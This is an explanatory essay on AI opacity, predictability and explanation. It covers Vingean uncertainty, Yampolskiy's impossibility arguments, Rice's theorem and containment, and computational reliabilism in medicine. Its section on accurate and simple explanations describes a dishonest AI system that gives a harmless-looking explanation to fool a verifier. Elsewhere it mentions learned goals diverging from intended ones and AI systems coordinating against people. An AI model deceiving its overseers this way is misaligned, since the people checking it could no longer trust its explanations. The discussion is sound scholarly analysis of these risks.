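# Opacity, predictability and explanation in increasingly capable AI systems

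## What opacity, prediction and explanation mean for a trained AI system

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it does what it does. Computer programs have long been opaque to the people who use them; few bank customers, for example, could ever have read the code that ran their accounts. With the AI systems of the 2010s and 2020s, even the engineers who make a system often cannot find out why it behaves as it does, despite having access to all its files. Opacity matters because people want to predict and explain what a system does. Predicting a system means forecasting a stated feature of its behaviour before observing it. Explaining it means giving an account of why it produced a behaviour, accurate enough to work out what it would have done if the causes had been different.

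### Training in place of programming

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A large network has billions of weights, which engineers don't set individually. Training begins with arbitrary values. The software feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error, changes the weights slightly and repeats the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, states that this first stage of training involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. For a language model, the kind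 of network behind a chat system, the examples are text and the task is to predict the next word or piece of a word.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, and they are scored by a person or by a program that can check a sum or run code. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer decides what earns a good score but does not specify how the network should produce answers that earn one.

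Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and a model that produces it is called a reasoning model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without a chain of thought using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. The model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, identified the pencil and candle as poor fits, and chose the coffee bean. Developers can choose whether to show users this text.

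Developers choose a neural network's general architecture, its learning algorithm, and the data or environment it learns from, as Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. They do not decide the values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need not understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases do not. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers the summary "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", which overstates things a little because the choices developers make are large ones.

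Researchers trained a very small network on an easy task, modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. The network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves, rather than adding the numbers as a person would. The researchers understood this only in retrospect, although they could read every weight from the start. Developers usually can, as Zednik points out, but they lack an account of what the weights do together, because the effect of any one weight depends on many others and the patterns a network has learned often do not correspond to individual weights.

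### Opaque to whom, and about what

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and search rankings. A company or state may keep the workings secret, the person affected may lack the technical skill to follow them, or the opacity may come from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Disclosure removes secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for a lack of skill, but the third kind of opacity may remain even after full disclosure to experts.

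All three kinds of opacity can be present at once. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, describes an organisation that uses a company's model over an online connection. The organisation can send questions and read answers, but has no access to the internal states that a technical analysis would need. Even if the company gave access to its files, a police force in this position would still need specialists, who would still have to work out how the network operates. Only the company's secrecy is deliberate opacity, meaning a choice to withhold information about a system from someone who could otherwise have it.

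Most philosophers start from a definition of opacity that predates this generation of AI and concerns computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps one would cite to account for the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque because they run through too many steps too fast for any human or group of humans to follow.

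Because of the word "all", this definition makes a pocket calculator opaque to nearly everyone who owns one. In a 2021 article on simulations, Beisbart instead proposed that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition by degree fits AI better, since researchers can often give a true but incomplete account of why a network gave an answer.

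What counts as impossible to know under Humphreys's definition of opacity depends partly on the tools people have. His critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss raised the example of the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. Physicists can write down its equations but can solve them only by step-by-step numerical computation. Humphreys agreed that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians invented new functions that solved the equations outright. Zednik also reads the impossibility as practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power that better methods of analysis can reduce. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque "in principle" as well as in practice, but one of their grounds is that the mathematics or natural laws involved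 may not yet be known, and later discoveries could remove that ground. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues instead that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the observer's limits. If he is right, a cleverer or better-trained observer would not remove it.

Zednik's own contribution was to make opacity depend on the question being asked as well as on the person asking it. His example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone. The bank teller has to know *what* the system takes in and puts out, for instance that it wants a date of birth with the year first. The back-office employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. The applicant wants to know *why* the system rated her as it did, in terms of her income or address. A regulator needs to find out whether the system has learned to treat a foreign birthplace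 as a sign of risk. The engineer asks *how* the system gets from input to output, and *where* in it the relevant steps take place, because she may have to change them. The same system can therefore be transparent to the teller and opaque to the regulator. Zednik also notes that several of these people don't need to look inside the system, because their questions are about the facts in the world that its behaviour tracks.

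It follows that "this model is opaque" is an unfinished sentence. A reader should ask to whom, and about what.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when the person affected by a decision does not know how it was made but the institution could find out. Under standard or "black box" opacity, even experts cannot explain the output of a trained network. Under deep opacity, even the best experts working in ideal conditions *cannot possibly* know what the system might do. Müller's argument for deep opacity is about data, not the depth of neural networks. A hospital that publishes anonymous records can test whether today's methods would identify the patients, but it cannot test methods nobody has invented or combinations with datasets nobody has yet released. It therefore cannot justify a promise that the records reveal nothing personal.

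That seems right, and it would be even if the hospital had never used a neural network. It is a reason to distrust guarantees about what a body of data could ever reveal. It doesn't show that a trained model's workings must stay hidden from everyone who studies them, and whether they will is a question for research.

### Predicting a system and explaining it

Predicting what something will do is different from explaining why it does it, though people conflate the two because familiar machines allow both. A mechanic who knows how a kettle works can explain why it boils and predict that it will. Paracetamol lowers a fever dependably enough for parents to rely on it, but pharmacologists still argue about how it does so. A physicist can explain how a thrown die bounces but cannot predict which face will come up. Many people with migraine can neither foresee the next attack nor learn from their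 doctors why it came on that day.

AI research has programmes for both prediction and explanation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a field that builds a separate model to predict, before a system runs, whether it will perform well or safely on a particular case. This predictor need not explain how the system works. Sharkey and colleagues work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by examining its internal computations. They define understanding partly by its uses. Someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing the mechanism lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical aim. Researchers have not yet settled what such an explanation must look like, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

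We can sometimes predict a system's behaviour from its record alone, but knowing its mechanism helps when conditions change. Zednik retells a story, which he considers probably apocryphal, of a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Someone who knew only its record would have predicted success on a sunny battlefield with either army's tanks, while someone who knew it was sorting by weather would have expected it to mistake enemy tanks there for friendly ones.

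An explanation can also sound plausible without giving the real reasons for an answer, and language models produce such explanations easily. The model that answered "sugar cube" justified every line of the riddle, even claiming that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same survey, warns that asking a model to explain its decision can produce misleading answers. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* describes a police officer who reads a machine-written risk summary and cannot tell whether the stated reasons are the basis of the assessment or merely the most plausible justification for it.

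### Four things one may try to predict

People who disagree about whether AI is predictable are often talking about predicting different things. For example, a hospital might want a language model to sort referral letters by urgency.

The most abstract target is the model's average error on text. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, its error on that word is −log *p*, which is zero when the model was certain of that word and grows as *p* falls. Averaging this error over many words gives a single number, which the hospital has no direct use for. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate this average to a model's size and training.

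This report focuses more on the score on a task, such as the share of a thousand test letters that the model sorts correctly. A score describes performance on the test that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, so a forecast of "the model's cultural knowledge" would be of little use unless it specified which culture.

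It is harder to predict how the model will sort a particular letter than how many errors it will make overall. Suppose it sorts 98% of letters correctly and its errors are independent of one another. Over 10,000 letters, the hospital can expect about 200 mistakes, usually within 14 or so either way, but it can't tell in advance which patients will be affected. Predicting the exact wording of an answer is harder still, because chat systems commonly draw each word at random from the probabilities the network computes. Small changes in the input can also affect the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that adding a few irrelevant facts to a maths problem can lower models' accuracy considerably, and that models can give inconsistent answers even to identical questions.

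The last concern is how the system behaves after release, when the referral form changes or a doctor learns which phrases move a patient up the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the common finding that systems do better in tests before release than in real conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for caution. Two systems with different internal models of the world can behave identically in every situation an observer has watched, and then behave differently in a new one. The paper calls a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can use its past behaviour, and stated assumptions about how that behaviour relates to its internal model, to rule out at least one decision with certainty. The system is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability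 may be enough for a safety engineer if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

Much of the field currently relies on trial and error. Researchers can forecast some things, such as how the best learning rate changes as models grow, but *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that successful results typically come from experiments and seldom from predictions that experiments later confirm.

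### The questions in dispute

Can deliberately limiting transparency ever make a system safer? What do designers and overseers miss because a system is opaque to them? Does greater capability make systems harder to predict and explain, so that people can say least about the systems that could do the most harm?

Some writers argue on principle that people cannot predict or explain the choices of a system smarter than they are. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a superior chess program, whose moves nobody can predict without being able to beat it. Others hold that reliability in tests and in use can replace explanation, as it does for paracetamol. Wood and Rebera similarly claim that people with sound judgment and a minimum of working knowledge can use opaque systems responsibly. Much interpretability research is based on the opposite view, that good behaviour under observation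 is not enough to justify trust and someone has to inspect the mechanism. Defenders of deliberate opacity maintain that disclosing some information about a system would do more harm than good, because attackers, rivals or the model itself could use it.

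## The argument that people cannot predict or explain a system smarter than themselves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines minds greater than their own has this problem. An author can call a character brilliant, but can't give that character a plan that the author isn't clever enough to think of.

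*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, quotes Vinge's story and applies its lesson to chess. Anyone who could predict a better player's every move could play equally well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) discuss Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have written out a reply to every position because there are far too many, and a table of moves they thought good would have played no better than they did. Instead, they wrote a program that searched through possible continuations. They could no longer foresee how it would answer a particular attack on its king, but they had good reason to believe that its moves would tend to lead to won positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the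 makers of a general AI to be in the same situation even if they do everything right, and they admit that this sounds odd. They imagine an engineer who assures everyone that his aeroplane's design is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a random process. In Arbital's example, a person assigns a probability to each legal move in every position Deep Blue meets, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The person's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but they expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a fair chance against RandomBlue. An odd move by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the person missed, whereas an odd move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad move. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less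 sure of a capable system's individual actions and more sure of where they will lead. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about Stockfish 17, a current chess program. Arbital allows an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best possible play.

### Yampolskiy's proof

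Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the observation into a proof by contradiction. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
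3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. The supposition is therefore false.

Step 3 holds only for people who reach the decisions by their own thinking. Suppose a clerk owns a second copy of a chess program that uses no randomness. By giving it the same position and the same thinking time, he can predict every move the first copy makes, but nobody would call him a great chess player. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* accordingly limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader objected beneath that entry that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out all its computations on paper, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The objection is right in principle. However, if a program examines 100 million positions a second, a person who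 checks one position a second needs more than three years to follow a single second of its search.

Developers can apply the clerk's method in practice without pencil and paper, because they have copies of their own models and can run them on any situation they can reproduce. This doesn't help with situations they haven't thought of, and running a copy of a dangerous system may itself be dangerous.

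The proof also concerns predicting every decision exactly. A person could still predict *some* of the decisions without contradiction, as a beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) grant that the proof does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to use. They mark the result as proven but "not rigorous" and question the definition of "superhuman". They also ask, without answering, how much predictability short of perfection would be enough.

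Quite a lot about a smarter system may remain predictable, and Yampolskiy himself collects examples. Nick Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to behave in some respects as economists expect rational agents to behave. Michael Nielsen proposed starting from the laws of physics and ruling out whatever they forbid. For example, even a very clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied processes whose details people can work out only by running them step by step, and found that some follow simpler rules when described coarsely. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) adds the case of a novice who plays a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

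Safety engineers often want the novice's kind of knowledge, and they can get it without being smarter than the program. They can be sure that a chess program's next move will be legal without predicting the move, provided the software correctly generates only legal moves. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but this does not follow from his proof alone, though it would if safety required knowing each action in advance. If safety requires only ruling out a class of harmful actions, someone still has to show that the system cannot take them. This is easy for a program that can only make chess moves and much harder for one that writes and runs its own code on the internet.

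### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess ratings put numbers on the difference between moves and outcomes. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. The gap between two ratings then gives the stronger player's expected score in a game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

With a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, about 0.91. With a gap of 800, it is 1/1.01, about 0.99. A score between 0 and 1 with mean *m* has a variance of at most *m*(1 − *m*). This bound limits how far the total over a long match is likely to stray from its expected value.

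| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Expected points from 100 games | Standard deviation of that total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 76 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 | 2.9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 99 | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that the games are independent. As the gap between the players widens, the result becomes easier to forecast, although the weaker player gets no better at guessing the moves. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence may hold for the moves, but it does not hold for the results.

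All of this assumes that the stronger player is trying to win. If a grandmaster decides to let her small son beat her, she is as skilled as ever, but the formula wrongly predicts with near certainty that she will win. Her skill still makes her more likely to get the result she wants, but anyone who is mistaken about what she wants will confidently predict the wrong outcome. Deep Blue's programmers didn't have this problem because they had written the criterion for winning into the program themselves.

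For an observer to predict an outcome from an agent's goal, skill must also be able to affect that outcome. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a pinball game in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks. If a superhuman player wanted the ball to end up in a certain corner after 20 bounces, but could not touch it on the way, knowing her goal would hardly help an observer predict where it would go.

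In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that people can know the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will bring it closer to winning without predicting the move itself. But they ask how anyone would know the goal of a trained system. If a "goal" is just a summary of what the system tends to do, in the sense that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them, then using the goal to predict behaviour is circular. If the system acquires its goal in training, the goal may not be the intended one. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth might start painting the ground red once it has access to red paint. Engineers could be sure of a goal they had written in by hand, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider doing so a "technological fantasy" for the kind of system most likely to reach general intelligence.

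This is a good reason to be less confident about systems that learn their goals than Deep Blue's programmers were about Deep Blue, but it doesn't mean such systems are unpredictable in principle. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a reliable way to specify a system's goal would nearly solve the prediction problem, so predicting these systems depends largely on finding out what they have learned to pursue.

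### Accurate explanations and simple ones

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that no explanation of some decisions by an advanced system can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He gives the example of a neural network that considers a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. If the lender reports all hundred facts and all the network's weights, the applicant receives a copy of the model but understands the decision no better. If the lender cites only the one or two most important facts, she can follow the explanation, but the other 98 or so also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

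Yampolskiy's dilemma applies to anyone who wants a single explanation to answer every possible question about a decision, but most people want to know something narrower. Suppose the lender reruns the application with different incomes and finds that another £3,000 a year would have turned the refusal into an approval. That finding is short and exactly true, and it doesn't ignore the other 99 facts, because the test held them fixed. A regulator can test the effect of the applicant's birthplace in the same way, but she will need to test many applications because birthplace may matter only in combination with something else. These tests don't provide a compact account of the whole network, and if no such account exists, the dilemma still applies to anyone who wants one.

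He tries to show that sometimes it cannot exist by treating an explanation as lossless compression, a shorter description that keeps all the relevant information. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without loss. No method can shorten more than about one string in 500 by ten digits or more. That figure applies to strings picked at random, such as records of coin tosses, but English text compresses easily because it is full of regularities. The counting argument does not show whether a trained network is more like the text or the coin tosses. The small network that learned clock arithmetic turned out to be quite like the text, since a brief description in terms of waves accounts for what its many weights do together.

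Yampolskiy's other argument treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a mathematical proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess system might explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Some proofs are too long for anyone to check, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given consistent set of axioms. Yampolskiy reasons that if decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation.

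However, this addresses whether the queen sacrifice was sound, which is a separate question from why the program played it. The second question has an answer even if the sacrifice was a blunder. The computation that led to the move was finite, and engineers can record it, even if the record is hard to read. Brcic and Yampolskiy list unexplainability as not proven and note that the argument equates explanation with proof.

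Yampolskiy also compares adults facing a superintelligence with small children. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may hear that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join in the mother's tummy. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be at least as wide as the gap between an adult and a five-year-old. But the simplified answer still teaches the child something true, unlike the story about the stork, and the child can learn more later. Researchers have similarly taught grandmasters concepts extracted from a superhuman chess system.

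A more serious worry is that an untrustworthy system could choose which simplification people hear. Brcic and Yampolskiy imagine a decision-maker, an explainer and a verifier who can veto the decision. Many explanations simpler than the full record of the computation are consistent with the same decision, and the verifier cannot tell from consistency alone which is right. A dishonest system can therefore make a harmful decision and offer a harmless explanation that fits it, and the better it can model the verifier, the more it can gain by doing so. Their survey only sketches a proof. The argument is convincing if the verifier has only the decision and the explanation, but a verifier who can rerun the system with altered inputs or examine its internal computations can rule out some of the false explanations.

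### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that applies to programs regardless of their intelligence. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it tests numbers for being prime, an example from *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

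The same reasoning applies to safety. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose we had a perfect safety checker. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and does something harmful if and only if P stops. We could then use the checker to decide whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible, so there is no perfect safety checker. Alfonseca and colleagues used this argument in 2021 to claim that people could not contain a superintelligence.

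Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that, by the same argument, no general method can decide whether a program will behave like a calculator, yet people make reliable calculators. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe, and engineers can choose to build a program they know how to check. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "cannot tell" and refuse to run any program that gets this result.

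For a neural network by itself, the difficulty is mainly the amount of computation required. A language model computes its next word in a fixed number of steps, so the calculation always stops. There are finitely many inputs of a given length, so in principle one could try them all. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10^50 possible inputs that are just ten pieces long.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the theorem becomes a threat again when a system can run any program, as language models can if they have enough external storage. Strictly speaking, they write, one can show safety only for systems that lack this ability. That seems too strong. Suppose a programming language has no instruction for opening a network connection. Even if its interpreter, the software that runs programs in the language, can perform any computation, engineers can still prove that no program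 it runs will open a connection. But no method can answer every question about what those programs will do.

The essay also offers an argument that it describes as more general but less rigorous. The argument assumes that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the system's behaviour would be safe, the system could apply the algorithm to itself and learn the result early, which would contradict the assumption. The essay concludes that no such algorithm exists. One example is a person choosing between pasta and ratatouille for dinner. An observer who knew enough about the person's brain might predict the choice, but the person has no quicker way to find out than to think about it.

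Yet the same person can be very confident, before thinking about dinner, that he won't decide to poison his guests. He can know that he won't make a certain kind of decision without knowing what he will decide. A defender of the argument could answer that this is not certainty, because deliberation might always turn up a reason he had not foreseen. That is a fair reason for caution about a system that may think of reasons no human has thought of, but the impossibility claim still rests on an intuition about deliberation.

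### Whether alignment needs ever more precise prediction

The essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, considers gradual increases in intelligence instead of a single threshold. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.) It starts from the claim that a system needs a good model of a complex environment to act well in it. More intelligent systems have better models, and predicting their actions requires capturing what those models contribute. Prediction therefore gets harder as intelligence grows, and becomes impossible if the gap is wide enough. The essay judges it implausible in practice that a less intelligent predictor could make up for its worse model with a faster or simpler method.

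It then argues that alignment requires predicting a system's actions or its goals, and that the prediction has to be more precise for a more capable system. Training may produce a goal that only approximates the intended one. A weak system that pursues the approximation may do roughly what people wanted, but a stronger one can pursue it so far that it no longer serves the intended goal. The essay cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that if an objective covers only some of what people care about, under plausible assumptions maximising it eventually makes them worse off, with no limit on how much worse. This gives a partial answer to Brcic and Yampolskiy's question about how much predictability is sufficient, namely that the amount rises with capability.

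The essay is less convincing when it argues that goals themselves become harder to predict because a system's value function depends on its model of the world. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward the system can expect from each situation onwards. The essay often treats "goal" and "value function" as interchangeable, but its argument works only for the value function. People could know a system's goal without being able to follow how it evaluates its situation. Deep Blue's evaluation of a difficult position was surely harder to predict than a beginner's, but its goal was checkmate, just like the beginner's.

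The essay acknowledges that people would get more than one attempt at choosing the right goal if the system let them correct it, though they would still have to predict its goals each time. The essay also leaves open whether interpretability gets harder as systems become more intelligent. Some developers plan to use future AI systems to help solve alignment, but the essay concludes that nobody knows whether that help will grow faster than the problem.

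One reader asked whether AI systems would also find it hard to predict each other's values and reactions, and so be less likely to act as one. The reply was that they would, but that some systems might dominate the others and make them act as one anyway. If the reader is right, unpredictability would hinder AI systems that tried to work together against people. Copies of the same model would have less difficulty, since each could predict the others by considering what it would do itself.

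## The argument that tested reliability can replace explanation

Several philosophers hold that people can responsibly use a system nobody can explain if they have good evidence that it works. They accept that neural networks are opaque but don't think this settles whether people should rely on them. They most often draw a comparison with medicine.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

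Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades and still don't know for certain why it helps. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against a blanket requirement that medical AI be explainable. He argued that medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, so a well-run trial is often better evidence than the theory behind a treatment. *Putting explainable AI in context*, a paper on medical AI, quotes his view that "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task".

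Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made a recurrence less likely, until trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those taking the supplements were developing the disease, and dying, more often than those who weren't.

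London adds that a doctor's judgement is also opaque. Nobody can inspect what happens in a clinician's brain, whereas a hospital can run a program on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes. If the hospital prefers a less accurate program only because staff can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. But London wants hospitals to use a system only for the tasks on which testers have confirmed its accuracy, to compare it with standard care in a trial, and to keep checking it as clinical practice changes.

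Some people who work in medicine think this way. One interviewee in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of rare-disease diagnosis, would trust an AI system on the evidence of a good randomised trial, as they would a new heart drug. Others in the study wanted to know how the algorithms worked.

The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a drug trial usually measures what happens to patients, while developers often measure only how well a program's answers match the correct labels. A more accurate program may help patients less than a less accurate one if doctors misread or ignore its output. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with its help. Explanations may not solve this, since the review *Application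 of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that they can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

A trial of the doctor and the program together would answer most of this worry. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of machine-learning systems adopt a practice from medical research. Medical researchers assess what the paper calls an intervention ensemble, roughly a drug together with the dose, patients and conditions for which it works. Developers would assemble and assess an equivalent package for their system, including the limits beyond which it stops being reliable.

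Maya Krishnan questioned the demand for interpretability more directly in a 2020 paper. According to Pedeferri's summary in *Against Interpretability* (2021), she argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified belief in the output or an assurance that the system does not discriminate, and that there may be other ways to get it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already found that the motives for interpretability are diverse and sometimes conflict.

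### Computational reliabilism

In the theory of knowledge, process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the view to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called their version computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

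They imagine dose-AI, an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right. The formal statement of the view compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

A run of correct doses is therefore not enough, since staff also need reason to think it wasn't luck. Durán and Jongsma adopt four kinds of evidence, called reliability indicators. Developers can check the program against known solutions and experimental data, and analyse whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it. They can also look at how similar methods have succeeded or failed, and draw on expert judgement.

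Accuracy alone does not make a system reliable in this sense. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the first result was not due to overfitting, which means learning accidental features of the training examples. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any body of knowledge about them.

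This makes the view more sensible but harder to apply. A hospital that wants to know whether dose-AI is reliable has to weigh test scores, expert opinion and past experience, and Durán leaves open what it should do when they conflict. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* likewise finds that computational reliabilism does not adequately address how its indicators confer reliability.

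Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency doesn't solve the problem it is meant to solve. If a hospital buys a second program to explain the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the second describes the first correctly. If the second program is also opaque, she is no better off. This is a fair objection to accepting such explanations without testing them, but she could test one by changing the factor it names and seeing whether the dose changes. Durán and Jongsma also count transparency as a further indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

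They also don't think that a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. If a reliable program detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both put safety first, and the program's accuracy doesn't determine which of them is right. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also separates reliability from moral questions such as fairness and legitimacy. It makes developers and the authorities that use a model responsible for showing that it is reliable, because the people affected can't be expected to have the statistical expertise.

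### Trusting a system as people trust an expert

A patient who accepts an oncologist's advice usually couldn't follow the full reasoning behind it without years of training. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that deferring to an expert can be more rational than relying on one's own reasoning. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) uses the relationship between layperson and expert as a model for opaque AI.

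Ross sets strict conditions for using an opaque model. The task must be one that neither people nor transparent models have done at the scale required, and that transparent models cannot do in practice. It must also be impossible to explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. The expected benefit must exceed both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. Ross acknowledges that many opaque systems already in use may not meet these conditions.

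Patients can't examine a doctor's knowledge, so they rely on institutions that license doctors and can withdraw the licence. Ross hopes that similar bodies will certify AI systems. She also suggests building several independent models and checking whether they agree. Suppose three models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, one in 730 of the answers they all agree on will be wrong. If they all make the same errors, one in ten will be wrong. Models trained on much the same data could easily be closer to the second case, which is why Ross asks for different data and designs.

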